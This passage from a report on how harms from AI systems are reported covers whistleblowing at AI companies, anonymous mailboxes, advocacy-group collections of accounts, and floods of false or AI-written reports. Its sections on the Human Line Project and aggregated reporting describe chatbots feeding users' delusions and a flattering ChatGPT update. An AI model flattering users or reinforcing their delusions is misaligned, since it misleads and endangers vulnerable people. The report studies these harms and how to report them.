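On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. OpenAI called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

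The researchers dispute this account and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said OpenAI had objected to the way he communicated with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI models, and that talking to METR was part of his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

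In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch (2026) treats the dismissals as evidence that AI companies cannot be left to regulate themselves. Koch helps AI whistleblowers and is not a neutral observer. A company needs to be able to dismiss people who mishandle secrets, but an outsider who has not seen the messages to METR cannot tell whether OpenAI dismissed these people for that reason or to punish criticism. Sayidali and colleagues describe a similar difficulty with an earlier case, in which OpenAI fired a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said that she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denies.

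A written ban on retaliation does not settle such disputes. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy prohibits retaliation against employees who raise issues, including about AI safety. Even if the company follows the policy exactly, staff can still be unsure whether it would regard their own conduct as raising a concern or as leaking. SB 53 would not remove that doubt, because it protects disclosures to the state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to a private evaluator such as METR. An anonymous mailbox would have been little help either, since OpenAI presumably knew which of its staff worked with METR.

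We don't know whether the dismissals have silenced other employees. The researchers expressed this as a fear, and colleagues who have stopped speaking up are unlikely to say so. If AIWI had run its survey before the dismissals and repeated it afterwards, comparing the answers could give some indication.

### Contractors, data workers and content moderators

AI companies depend on people they do not employ. Data workers label examples and rate a model's answers, and content moderators remove violent or hateful material, often for an outsourcing firm in another country. They may be the first to notice that a model mishandles a dialect or lets through abuse of a particular minority. Many are on short contracts, and a firm can drop them by no longer sending work.

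In 2019 the outsourcing firm Sama dismissed Daniel Motaung, who moderated Facebook posts in Nairobi, after he tried to organise his colleagues. He later sued Sama and Facebook's owner, Meta. Sama denied wrongdoing, and Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no jurisdiction over it. In 2025, Wired reported that more than 200 contractors who worked on Google's AI products had lost their jobs during a dispute over pay and conditions. Google replied that they worked for GlobalLogic or its subcontractors. Outsourced workers like these may not know which company to complain to, and each company can refer them to the other.

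Legal protection for contractors varies. The EU tool accepts reports from contractors, and EU law protects people who work for a company's suppliers, but a moderator in Nairobi on a Kenyan contract would probably have to rely on confidentiality alone. New York protects many independent contractors. SB 53 covers only employees, so a contractor who tests a model for dangerous abilities has less protection than an employee who does the same work. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) includes a question to AI companies about whether their own policies protect contractors.

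AI can also harm data workers, and may have harmed the one who blamed an AI tool for the closure of their account. Such a worker might need to report the system as both an insider and a victim, but most channels accept only one kind of report.

### The two-way anonymous mailbox

A two-way mailbox lets the receiving body put questions to an anonymous sender. GlobaLeaks (2024) describes how its free software does this:

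1. The sender answers a questionnaire on a website and can attach files.
2. The system gives the sender a random 16-digit code, called a receipt, and stores the report under it.
3. Someone at the receiving body reads the report and leaves questions in the mailbox.
4. The sender returns to the website, enters the code, reads the questions and replies or adds evidence.

The receiving body never needs an email address or telephone number. But it cannot remind a sender to return, and a sender who loses the code can no longer open the mailbox. The New York portal works in a similar way, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *New York Attorney General's Office Launches First-in-Nation Whistleblower Portal*, and requires users to download Tor, software that hides their location by passing messages through several computers.

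Senders have to take some precautions that the mailbox cannot take for them. Whistleblower Aid, an American charity, tells people not to use their employer's computer. It advises them to take a personal laptop to a Wi-Fi network with no connection to them or their employer, such as one in a coffee shop in a different neighbourhood, and install Tor there. An AI engineer can follow these instructions, but a benefits claimant may own only a phone, and the instructions could make a complaint about a stopped payment seem far more dangerous than it is. A channel for claimants would need a simpler option, with a plain explanation of what information about the sender it does not hide.

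### When only a few people know

Software can conceal where a message came from, but the content may still give the sender away. If 200 people in the benefits office knew a fact, a manager looking for the source would have 200 suspects. If only 12 people had seen the monthly figures for referrals by nationality, and only 3 of them had attended the meeting the report describes, the manager would have 3 suspects. If one of them had objected at the meeting, the manager would probably blame that person, perhaps wrongly.

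American investigators used this kind of elimination in 2017, after The Intercept obtained a secret report on Russian hacking. Records showed that six people had printed the report. One of them, a contractor named Reality Winner, had also emailed The Intercept from her work computer about an unrelated subject. She was sentenced to more than five years in prison.

Employers sometimes try to identify anonymous reporters too. In 2016, the chief executive of Barclays, Jes Staley, asked the bank's security team to find out who had written an anonymous letter about a senior recruit. The team failed, and in 2018 British regulators fined Staley about £642,000.

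A sender can leave out revealing details, but these are often the details that would let someone check the report. The receiving body can do more to protect the sender. International rules forbid labour inspectors to tell an employer that a complaint prompted their visit. An AI regulator could follow the same practice by requesting referral figures from several benefits offices at once, so that the manager has no particular reason to look for a source. Legal protection also matters more when anonymous senders are easy to identify. EU whistleblower law covers people who reported anonymously and were later identified, provided that they meet its other conditions.

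### Are anonymous reports less reliable?

Investigators confirm a smaller share of anonymous reports than of named ones. NAVEX, which runs reporting hotlines for employers, publishes annual figures from its clients. In recent years, investigators have typically confirmed close to half of named reports and around a third of anonymous ones. The figures cover workplace misconduct in general, and comparable figures for AI companies are not available.

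The gap could arise even if anonymous senders are as honest as named ones. Investigators usually record a report as unsubstantiated when they cannot establish what happened, even if the report is true, and this is harder to establish when the sender cannot be questioned. In NAVEX's data, only about a third of anonymous senders come back to check for messages. People may also choose anonymity more often for complaints that are harder to prove whoever makes them, such as accusations against a senior manager.

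A company can also confirm a smaller share of reports and still find more problems. Suppose it receives 100 named reports and confirms 50. It then opens an anonymous channel, receives 60 more reports and confirms 20 of them. Its overall confirmation rate falls from 50% to 44%, but it now knows of 70 real problems instead of 50. It also has to carry out 40 more investigations that confirm nothing, and some of these will put innocent people under suspicion.

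Companies will probably have to accept this trade-off. In *Increased Anonymous Reporting is a Signal Compliance Leaders Cannot Ignore*, Keating (2026) expects anonymous reporting to keep increasing because employees feel insecure in their jobs and fear retaliation. More reports need not be a bad sign. In a 2020 study of nearly two million internal reports at over 1,000 American companies, cited by AIWI, companies with more reports faced fewer government fines and lawsuits. The study does not prove that the reports prevented the fines, because well-run companies may attract more reports.

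The importance of the sender's name depends on where the evidence is. A worker who says that a supervisor threatened her in an empty corridor may be the only witness, so an investigator will need to speak to her. But if a caseworker writes that the model referred twice as many migrants after an update in March, an investigator with access to the office's records can check the claim without knowing who made it.

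## Reports on AI collected by affected people and advocacy groups

Some advocacy groups and some people harmed by AI have started to collect accounts of harm themselves. Unlike a caseworker, who can tell an investigator which records to open, a claimant who reports a fraud-detection model has only a letter, and it takes many letters to show a pattern.

### From a general form to airport face scans

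The Algorithmic Justice League (AJL), an American organisation that campaigns against harmful and biased AI, has an online form for people who believe an algorithm has harmed them. According to its *Harm Report* page, answers are optional and AJL replies within 48 hours on weekdays or 72 at weekends. AJL promises not to sell the data, and to send people a copy of their data or delete it if they ask by email. Visitors who are unsure whether AI affects them can follow a link to an explanation of AI harms.

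These promises are most useful to people who give their contact details. AJL cannot reply to someone who leaves none, and would probably struggle to find that person's report to delete it. A form that covers every kind of algorithm also makes patterns hard to find, since one report may be about a benefits decision and the next about a job application.

AJL has gathered more useful evidence by asking many people about one system, the face scans at American airport security checkpoints. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) uses software to compare travellers' faces with the photographs on their identity documents, and its policy lets them decline. In 2023 AJL began asking travellers to fill in a "scorecard". *Protect your face data. Join the #OptOutClub*, its campaign page, asked whether they had received clear information, whether they knew they could refuse and whether the technology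 had worked on them. *TSA Scorecard*, the page with the form, also told them that the scans were not mandatory.

AJL had received 864 responses by June 2025, according to Buolamwini, Raman and Dean's *Comply to Fly?* (2025). The analysis focuses on 420 of them, from 91 airports, about flights since March 2024, when the TSA considered the programme fully operational. Only four of these travellers said an officer had asked for their consent, and 74% said they had received no clear information about the scans. Of the 237 who asked to opt out, 195 succeeded, 29 failed and 13 were unsure. Of the 174 who did not ask, 83 did not know they could, 48 were scanned before they had the chance, and 35 felt uncomfortable asking or feared the consequences.

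These percentages do not describe American travellers in general. AJL found its respondents through its own website, newsletters and social media, and more than half of them asked to opt out, probably a far higher share than in an ordinary security queue. But some findings do not require a representative sample. If the TSA's policy is that anyone may decline, 29 credible accounts of failed attempts to opt out are enough to show that officers do not always follow it.

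The scorecards also reached people whom the official channel had missed. The TSA's complaint form had no category for facial recognition, and a federal privacy watchdog found only 97 complaints that mentioned it between May 2023 and February 2024. AJL had 310 usable scorecards for the period from 2023 to February 2024. The two figures are not quite comparable, because AJL invited good experiences as well as bad ones. Buolamwini and colleagues still have grounds to conclude that there were few complaints because complaining was difficult, not because people were unconcerned.

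The scorecards cannot show whether the software makes more mistakes with some groups. AJL began asking respondents for their race, age and gender in 2024 and found concerns in every group, but left the differences between groups for later research. Also, 65 of the 196 travellers who may have been scanned did not know whether the technology had worked. The privacy watchdog cites a test in which the software wrongly matched West African women aged 65 and over with someone else 5.36 times as often as Central American males aged 12 to 20. An older West African woman cannot tell from being scanned at a checkpoint that the software would be more likely to accept an impostor carrying her identity card.

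AJL presented early findings to the US Commission on Civil Rights and met TSA officials. Travellers reported seeing signs about the scans more often after March 2024 than before, though the TSA might have improved the signs anyway. AJL has since called for a dedicated complaints procedure and a halt to the scans, while the TSA planned to expand them from about 250 airports to more than 430. When the report appeared, a bipartisan bill on the scans was moving through Congress despite heavy lobbying by the industry, according to Fight for the Future's *Bombshell airport facial recognition report today* (2025).

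### Chatbot delusions and the Human Line Project

The Human Line Project has the largest collection of accounts about chatbots and mental health. Etienne Brisson, a Canadian business coach, started it after an uncle became convinced in 2025 that ChatGPT was sentient and spent three weeks in hospital against his will. Brisson searched Reddit for similar stories and invited the people who had posted them to fill in a Google form. In the first week he wrote to about 25 people, and the ten or so who replied described six deaths or hospitalisations (Michigan Public, *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other*, 2026). By June 2026 the project had almost 450 stories from 31 countries (Mills Rodrigo, *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, 2026).

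The project also runs a support group of about 200 people on the chat platform Discord. The group gives people a reason to contact the project even if no company or regulator responds.

It also helps people recognise what has happened to them. James, a ChatGPT user in New York State, spent $900 on computer equipment to free the chatbot from OpenAI. He realised his mistake when he read a newspaper interview with Allan Brooks, a founding member of the group, who had been through something similar. Since people in the middle of a delusion rarely think they have anything to report, the group is also open to their friends and relatives. Several members give journalists only a nickname or part of their name, including James, who fears repercussions at work.

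Some members have given the project their chat logs, which researchers at Stanford University have used to study how delusions develop. They analysed nearly 400,000 messages from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm. The Logic (2026) reports that the chatbots showed signs of delusion in nearly half of the conversations. According to one resulting paper, a user can start a delusion and the chatbot acts as a "flywheel" that keeps it going. The researchers could not have learned this from a questionnaire, but they cannot estimate how often chatbots cause harm from a sample in which everyone was harmed.

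OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of mania or psychosis, which would be about 560,000 of 800 million people. Outsiders cannot check the estimate, and a chat log alone may not show whether the user later lost a job or went to hospital. The project has far fewer cases but can ask the people involved, or their families, what happened next.

Global Action Plan, a British charity, has a similar form for people's own experiences of chatbots or those of a friend or relative. The charity describes answers to its *Safer Socials* survey as "confidential and anonymous", but its research team can link them to contact details, so they are confidential rather than anonymous. The charity also warns that it must inform the authorities if it fears for someone's immediate safety. This exception is reasonable, and people need to know about it before they start writing.

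None of these channels caters specifically for migrants or benefit claimants.

### One system and an agreed trigger

Dai and colleagues propose a way to turn such accounts into a test of a particular system. They call it aggregated individual reporting, and it has the following parts:

1. The channel covers one "evaluated system", such as a chatbot or a bank's lending model.
2. Members of the affected population report specific experiences with it. This population can include people who never chose to use the system, or users' relatives.
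3. An administrator combines the reports as they arrive and looks for patterns.
4. If the reports match a pattern that the administrator has defined as a trigger, the administrator acts.

In the benefits example, the evaluated system would be the fraud model, and the affected population would be everyone whose claim it scores. A migrants' charity could be the administrator. The trigger might be a statistical test showing that the share of reports from migrants is too high to explain by chance or by differences in how readily people report. The charity might then ask for an independent audit or take the evidence to a lawyer. If it published the trigger in advance, the benefits office could not easily accuse it of picking a pattern afterwards to suit its campaign.

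Many complaint systems lack the third and fourth parts. For example, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint about a bank to that bank, which must respond. This may help the customer, but the system focuses on settling individual complaints. Outside researchers have found worrying trends by analysing the complaints together.

Dai and colleagues suspect that the lack of aggregation affected how OpenAI treated two problems in spring 2025. OpenAI withdrew the flattering ChatGPT update after likes and reposts on Twitter gave a rough count of how many people had noticed the problem. Around the same time, Reddit users described relatives with severe delusions, but their posts remained individual stories and did not lead to as decisive a response. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that the delusions were probably also harder to fix, because many had developed over weeks and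 could not be due to the update alone.

### Who should run the channel

The administrator can be the system's developer, an organisation that uses the system, or an outsider. The first two columns of advantages and drawbacks below come largely from Dai and colleagues.

| Administrator | Advantages | Drawbacks | In the benefits example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows when the system changed and can correct it | May narrow the channel's scope, ignore the findings or keep them secret | The company that built the fraud model |
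| Organisation that uses the system | Can change how staff use it and press the developer for improvements | Does not own the system and may share the blame | The benefits office |
| Outsider | Can use publicity or legal action | Sees little beyond the reports and cannot change the system | A migrants' charity |

A hospital system has tried the middle option with an AI scribe, software that drafts a medical note from a conversation between doctor and patient. Clinicians sent free-text comments about its mistakes, and researchers grouped similar comments and found types of error that could endanger patients. Dai and colleagues mention mistakes with medicines that must be taken on a schedule as an example of a pattern worth acting on. The hospital can report such a problem to the developer and warn its staff at the same time.

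Clinicians are well placed to catch these errors because they were in the room, whereas patients may never read the note. But some clinicians commented more readily than others, and the analysis did not correct for this. Doctors who are too busy to check a draft probably don't comment on it either.

Outsiders have had some success with narrower questions. In 2020 the Mozilla Foundation, an internet advocacy non-profit, released RegretsReporter, a browser extension for reporting YouTube videos that people wished they had not watched. Only 1,662 of the 37,380 volunteers (about 4%) sent reports, 3,362 in total, though some of the others may have seen nothing they regretted. Videos that YouTube had recommended made up a disproportionate share of the reports, and the problem was worst for people who did not speak English. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its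 algorithm as a result.

FairFare is a tool for ride-hailing drivers. Its developers worked with a drivers' union in Colorado to estimate how much of each passenger's fare the company kept. Over 18 months, they collected data on more than 76,000 trips from 45 drivers. Union organisers said the figures helped to shape and pass a 2024 state law requiring the companies to disclose more about pay.

RegretsReporter relied on people to report bad experiences, so its results depended on what they noticed and took the trouble to send. FairFare collected well-paid trips as well as badly paid ones, so drivers couldn't distort the average by sending only their worst fares. The 45 drivers may still have been unusual, since they came through a union. A charity could copy FairFare's method by asking claimants for every decision letter they had received in a year, including the favourable ones.

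### Who notices which harms

In a 2022 study cited by Dai and colleagues, Alicia DeVos and others watched users search for harmful behaviour in algorithms. They found that users' own experience of bias strongly guided where they looked and how they interpreted the results. Michelle Lam and colleagues had 17 people without technical training examine a program that detects toxic comments. The participants found problems that experts already knew about and some that had received little attention, such as the program's tendency to flag slurs that minorities have reclaimed.

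A channel with few members of a targeted group may therefore miss harms that only they would recognise. Migrants might notice, for instance, that checks tend to follow a trip abroad or a new residence permit. Most citizens would not think to look for this.

Most people who usually give feedback on software are men, and the largest age group is 35 to 44, according to research cited in *Along the Margins* (Olson, Guzmán and Kunneman, 2023). To hear from people this feedback underrepresents, the researchers collected 459,523 posts from 586 Reddit communities for groups such as disabled people, women, LGBTQIA+ people and people in the Global South. About 23,500 posts mentioned a large social platform. The researchers read a sample of 2,201 and found that ethical concerns were mainly about discrimination and misrepresentation.

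Reddit suits sensitive subjects because people can post from a "throwaway" account that has no link to their usual one. But only seven of the communities were for people who were homeless or close to it, and these supplied about 1% of the posts. Many posts were also hard to interpret because people were describing their lives rather than reviewing software. In the first trial round, the people labelling the posts had low agreement (0.38, where 1 is perfect).

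These people had not sent anyone a report, either. When Olson and colleagues printed an example, a post about pregnancy and Facebook, they changed the wording to protect its author. A reporting channel can ask people for permission before quoting them.

### Control over one's own evidence

Most online platforms decide how much evidence to take from a person who makes a report. *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examines how platforms handle reports of harassment by other users. If someone reports a message on Facebook Messenger, the platform's moderators receive the 30 most recent messages in the conversation. Google Chat sends 50 and WhatsApp sends five. A person reporting a single threat may also have to hand over an argument about money or health.

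Wang and colleagues compare this with an inquisitorial court, in which the judge directs the search for evidence. In an adversarial court the parties decide what to present. They reviewed the research, interviewed five moderators and seven users of Discord, and worked out how a reporting system could give users similar control without making it too easy to mislead moderators. Some of their ideas would suit reports about AI:

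- The sender chooses which parts of a conversation to include, and can replace a home address with the words "my home address".
- A moderator who needs a hidden passage asks for it and explains why. The sender can refuse, though the report may then carry less weight.
- The sender reveals their identity to only some of the moderators, or only at the end of the investigation.
- Moderators get the sender's consent before they contact anyone else about the case.

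This could encourage some people to report. In a 2020 survey of minors that Wang and colleagues cite, a quarter of those who had chosen not to report something online worried that the report would not be anonymous. However, the study only proposes designs and does not test them with users.

Giving senders control over what they report also makes it easier for them to mislead. A sender can leave out their own insults or forge a screenshot. One moderator caught a forgery only because the font was slightly wrong. Wang and colleagues suggest that the platform could confirm that a forwarded message is genuine and label the people in it as "reporter" and "reported" without naming them. This depends on trusting the platform, which is harder when the complaint is about the platform's own chatbot.

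A charity that collects benefit letters could offer a simpler version. An adviser would check that the original letter is genuine, then record only the office, the date and the reason given. If a pattern emerged, the charity would ask the claimants for more details, such as how long they have lived in the country. Anonymous senders would need a code, like the one GlobaLeaks issues, to correct or delete their report later without giving a name.

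### Money, unanswered questions and sensitive files

Outside groups often run out of money while the system they monitor is still in use. Many depend on grants from foundations, and Dai and colleagues note that many shut down. UberCheats, a browser extension that delivery workers used to check whether Uber had underpaid them, no longer exists. FairFare grew out of an earlier project, DriversSeat, and it is unclear whether anyone used the data collected under the old name. People who send in their records should know what will happen to those records if the group closes.

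Even advocacy groups that keep operating can have their reports ignored. American banks have to answer complaints that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards, but YouTube did not have to tell Mozilla what it had changed. A benefits office could likewise leave a charity's findings unanswered. The charity would be in a stronger position if the office had agreed beforehand to respond to any report that met the trigger.

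Advocacy groups also have their own interests. AJL wants the TSA to stop the face scans its respondents describe, and Brooks is suing OpenAI while helping to run the Human Line support group. A company will use both facts to dismiss the accounts, though neither makes them untrue. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) calls for strong standards to document and minimise conflicts of interest in AI incident reporting. The memo is about a New York law on large AI developers, but a small charity could follow the same advice by publishing how it found its respondents, how it sorted their answers and who funds it.

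The collected files may be the greatest danger. The 19 people in the Stanford research had exchanged an average of about 20,000 messages each with chatbots, and all of them had expressed romantic interest in or kinship with the software. A thief could use such a log for blackmail, and an employer or a divorcing spouse could use it against its author. In 2019 the US Department of Homeland Security lost images of 184,000 travellers from a face recognition trial, and a volunteer group is unlikely to have better security. It is safer for the group to hold only the material it needs. A count of stopped payments may need only an office, a date and a reason for each case, while a study of delusions needs the conversations themselves.

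## False and mass reporting: Scotland's hate crime form and American tip lines

Most channels for harm reports receive too few reports, but an open web form can receive thousands within days. Some come from people who want to make the form useless, and others from honest people who have misunderstood its purpose. Scotland's police published weekly figures on one such surge.

### Two weeks in Scotland

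The Hate Crime and Public Order (Scotland) Act, which came into force on 1 April 2024, made it a crime to stir up hatred over characteristics such as age, disability, religion and transgender identity. Critics thought the law threatened free speech, and senior officers had warned of a flood of complaints about online posts, according to the BBC's *More than 7,000 hate crime reports in first week of new law* (2024). The novelist J.K. Rowling challenged the police to arrest her over her posts about trans women, and the police confirmed that the posts were not criminal.

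Anyone could use the police's online form without giving a name. The figures in the table's first column come from Police Scotland's *Weekly Hate Crime and Incident Report* (2024), and those in the second come from the report it published a week later.

| | 1–7 April | 8–14 April | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online reports | 7,152 | 1,832 | −74% |
| Recorded hate crimes | 240 | 213 | −11% |
| Recorded hate incidents that were not crimes | 30 | 25 | −17% |

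The justice secretary said that almost half of the first week's reports arrived on the first day, according to Holyrood's *Online hate crime reports top 7,000 in first week of new law* (2024). Only 82 arrived on 14 April, according to the Scottish Police Authority's *Hate Crime Data Publication* (2024), which also lists 232 crimes for the first week instead of 240. The vast majority of reports in both weeks were anonymous, and the police took no further action after assessing them.

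The police received 5,320 fewer reports in the second week but recorded only 27 fewer crimes. Most of the extra reports in the first week therefore probably described nothing that the police would treat as a crime.

The 240 recorded crimes may not all have come from the 7,152 online reports, because hate crimes also reached the police by other routes. In the same week, officers added a hate crime tag to 430 other incidents, and people sent 141 emails and made 34 telephone calls about hate crimes. STV News divided 240 by 7,152 and reported that officers had found just 3% of the complaints to be crimes, but the share of online reports that led to a recorded crime could be as low as zero if all 240 crimes came from the other sources.

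A report that falls short of a crime can still be true. A person may truthfully describe an insult that is legal, or a real assault with too little detail for officers to pursue. A hundred people may also report the same post. Because most senders were anonymous, nobody can tell how many people sent the 7,152 reports or how many of them were lying.

The surge may also have hidden a real improvement in reporting. The 240 crimes were more than double the 99 recorded in the same week of 2023. Recorded hate crimes rose by 63% over the first six months, according to the BBC's *Recorded hate crimes in Scotland soar by 63% after law introduced*. The police attributed this to people being "more confident" in how officers handle hate crime, but that explanation is hard to test because both the law and the recording system had changed. The Scottish Government's *Hate crimes recorded by the police in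 Scotland, 2024-25* counts 8,538 crimes in the law's first year and warns against comparing that figure with earlier ones.

The police said their contact centres had coped, with minimal effect on frontline work, but opposition politicians and the officers' federation complained about the strain. A smaller organisation would have struggled. Reading 7,152 reports at five minutes each would take almost 600 hours, or about eight weeks' work for a migrants' charity with two full-time staff.

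### Tip lines that protesters flooded

Nobody knows how many people meant to disrupt Scotland's hate crime form. American protesters have deliberately flooded at least three tip lines because they objected to the lines' purpose.

A Texas law that took effect in September 2021 banned most abortions after about six weeks of pregnancy and let private citizens sue anyone who performed or assisted in one. Texas Right to Life, an anti-abortion group, ran a website that collected anonymous tips about violations. Young people on TikTok encouraged one another to send it invented tips and memes. NPR (2021) reported that the group added a captcha, a puzzle meant to block automated submissions, and said it had "completely anticipated" the trolls.

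The site's host did more damage than the protesters. On 2 September GoDaddy gave the group 24 hours to move the site, according to GBH's *GoDaddy is booting a site that sought anonymous tips about Texas abortions* (2021). GoDaddy's terms of service forbid collecting identifying information about people without their consent. By 7 September the site's address led to the group's main website, according to Ortutay and Stengle's *Activists protesting Texas abortion law focus their ire on this website* (2021). A spokeswoman for the group told them the law was "still enforced, with or without our website", and abortion providers said they were complying with it.

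Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, opened an online form on 23 March 2023 for people who had experienced harm from gender transition treatment or seen "troubling practices" at clinics (Missouri Attorney General, *Attorney General Bailey Launches Tip Line*, 2023). Protesters saw the form as a way to monitor transgender people and sent false names, fake stories and the script of *Bee Movie*, according to KCUR (2023). The Washington Blade's *Missouri AG’s office removes online anti-trans complaint form* (2023) reports that Bailey's office removed the form on 21 April and blamed "far-left activists" for trying to "hack our system". Archived copies that Truth or Fiction (2023) examined had fields for the sender's name, address, telephone number and email, so the form was not designed for anonymous reports.

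Bailey's investigation had begun in February with a whistleblower's allegations about one clinic, and it continued after the form was gone. In December 2023 he sued Washington University for the clinic's records (Missouri Attorney General, *Attorney General Bailey Files Suit Over St. Louis Pediatric Transgender Center’s Refusal*, 2023).

The third target was a federal portal called "End DEI", after diversity, equity and inclusion programmes. The U.S. Department of Education launched it on 27 February 2025 for reports of race or sex discrimination in publicly funded schools. The portal asked for an email address and the name of the school, and the department said it would use submissions to choose areas to investigate. Education Week (2025) noted that the launch came a day before the government's deadline for schools to end DEI programmes or risk losing federal money. The portal soon received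 many film scripts and newsletters from non-profits, according to The Advocate's *Trump and Moms for Liberty open snitch line for DEI in schools*. This shows that protesters could easily fill the portal, but not that they stopped the department from finding the reports it wanted.

The people who ran the tip lines in Texas and Missouri did not depend on them. Texas Right to Life had lawyers and volunteers outside clinics, and Bailey had a whistleblower and the courts. The benefits claimant has no such alternative, so a flood of false reports like the one that only annoyed Bailey could keep the claimant from being heard at all.

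### When the channel is aimed at the targeted group

Spam aside, these tip lines also show that a channel for reporting harm can itself put people at risk. Their organisers described them as ways to report harm or wrongdoing, much as a channel for targeted groups would be described. But reports to the Texas site could expose people who had helped a woman get an abortion, and Missouri invited strangers to use its form to describe the treatment of transgender patients.

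A reporting channel for the fraud model could drift from its purpose in the same way. If people could use the form to report "problems with benefit claims", some would accuse their migrant neighbours of cheating. The office might welcome those tips and even feed them back into the model as signs of fraud.

Anonymity makes false accusations against individuals especially dangerous, because the accused person cannot question the sender and the sender risks nothing. A false report about a system does less damage, because somebody has to check the office's records but no household loses its income in the meantime. A channel for AI harms can therefore accept only reports of decisions that affected the sender or someone who has agreed to the report. It can leave out any field for naming other private individuals and delete such names when people supply them anyway. GoDaddy's rule on consent is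 a reasonable model.

### Complaints as a business

Some people file mass reports to make money. American credit repair firms charge customers to challenge negative entries in their credit reports, and some send complaints in bulk to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which passes them to the companies concerned. The CFPB received more than 150,000 complaints about credit reporting in 2019 and more than five million in 2025. It blames the increase on credit repair firms, social media influencers, AI tools that act for consumers, and businesses that dispute accurate information to raise credit scores.

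Many of the complaints still led to a correction or some other change. The three big credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, reported granting such relief in 2.1 million cases in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Relief doesn't prove that a complaint was honest, and the companies defined it differently, but a great many of the people who complained clearly had real errors in their files.

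Defences against false and mass reporting have harmed some people with legitimate complaints. The credit bureaus screen out complaints that they think an undisclosed third party wrote. The CFPB and a congressional subcommittee found that these screens were too broad and dismissed legitimate concerns, according to ProPublica (2026). An accountant in Colorado had her ex-husband's $240,000 student loan on her credit record. She sent TransUnion a letter from the loan's manager confirming that the loan was his, and TransUnion replied by postcard that it did not believe the request came from her.

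Experian granted relief in nearly 20% of complaints in 2024 and under 1% in 2025. The company says many complaints are illegitimate. But Equifax faced the same flood of complaints, and its relief rate did not fall similarly. Equifax had signed an enforceable agreement with the regulator to improve how it handled disputes, while the government dropped or froze much of its other enforcement in 2025. A company can use a flood of complaints as an excuse to ignore everyone who complains, but this is harder when a regulator is still monitoring it.

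In February 2026 the CFPB added notices warning people to dispute credit errors with the credit bureaus first. People see the notices even before filing complaints about mortgages or debt collection, and consumer groups expect the notices to intimidate them, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (2026). The CFPB also began to require a confirmed email address and mobile number for online accounts, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB Announces Major Overhaul of Consumer Complaint System* (2026).

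### Reports written with AI

AI has made it easy to write a long, plausible report. Software companies noticed early because many run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report security flaws. Bugcrowd, which manages bounties, received more than four times as many submissions over three weeks in March 2026, and most were false alarms or poor AI-generated findings (Computing's *Bug bounty platforms battle rise in AI-slop reports*). In October 2026 Google halted its bounty for open-source software amid a surge of AI spam, according to a news report cited in *Copilot or Culprit* (2026).

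Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of curl, a widely used free program for transferring data, asked people who submitted reports to declare whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports they stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts. At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying for reports.

Stenberg wrote in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that the junk had gone by April. Almost every report now involved AI, and 15–16% described a confirmed vulnerability, at least as high a share as before the AI flood. Ending the payments may have driven away people who sent junk for money, and the AI tools had also improved. But reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the volunteers had to read all of them. They closed the channel for all of July to recover. In the week after reopening they received seven reports, one of which was a confirmed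 flaw, and Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, noted that the surge they had feared did not come. Curl's volunteers could take a month's break, but if a channel for reporting AI harms did the same, a claimant whose payment stopped on 1 July might miss an appeal deadline before it reopened.

Public services have had similar surges. Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, found 84 cases in 11 jurisdictions where a credible source blamed the public's use of AI for strain on a service. Officials blamed AI in 58 of them. In nearly all the cases, people used AI to write text and then submitted it themselves. The study cannot show how much of each surge AI caused, because it included only cases already attributed to AI.

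Many of these people had genuine problems. The Law Society of Ireland's *AI-driven complaints swamp EU ombudsman* (2026) reports that complaints to the European Ombudsman, who investigates EU institutions, rose by 54% in 2025, partly because AI tools had suggested the office to people looking for help. The Ombudsman also opened more inquiries, though only 19% more. Migrants who write the local language badly have more to gain from AI help than most people, and a filter that rejected AI-written text would reject their reports along with the spam.

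The bug reports suggest that it is better to judge a report by whether a reader can check its claim than by which tool wrote it. *Copilot or Culprit*, a study of 120,918 reports from 101 projects, found that reports were more often valid when AI had helped to reproduce or diagnose the bug.

### What each defence stops, and whom it deters

Every defence against flooding also costs honest people something. The table compares six that a channel for benefit claimants could use.

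| Defence | What it stops | What still gets through | Who may stay away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | One person posing as many | Real people who lie | Migrants who fear the authorities; people without documents or their own phone |
| Rate limits | Thousands of reports from one account or connection | Crowds who send one report each; very long reports | Hostel residents who share a connection; charities that report for many clients |
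| Requests for evidence | Jokes and careless reports | Forged documents | People who never got a letter, or who fear it would identify them |
| Corroboration | Single invented cases | Groups that agree on a story | People with a rare problem, or with nobody to back them up |
| Checking a random sample | Nothing on arrival, but it measures the flood | False reports outside the sample | Few people, unless checkers demand names |
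| Delayed publication | Publicity for a short surge | Slow, steady flooding | People who want quick proof that reporting matters |

Oyama, Kamba and Ota (2026), in *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era*, explain why making reporting harder can backfire. Stricter rules make it harder for honest researchers to report flaws but do not hinder criminals, who exploit flaws without reporting them. In the paper's mathematical model, tougher rules cut the number of expert researchers from about 26 to 9. If reading reports cost the company nothing, its total costs rose by 9%, because criminals reached more flaws first. The rules lowered total costs only if reading reports was expensive enough. The model leaves out people who send junk reports, so it cannot show how well the rules stop them. But its main point also applies to the benefits office, because the fraud model keeps flagging migrants even if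 they find the form too difficult.

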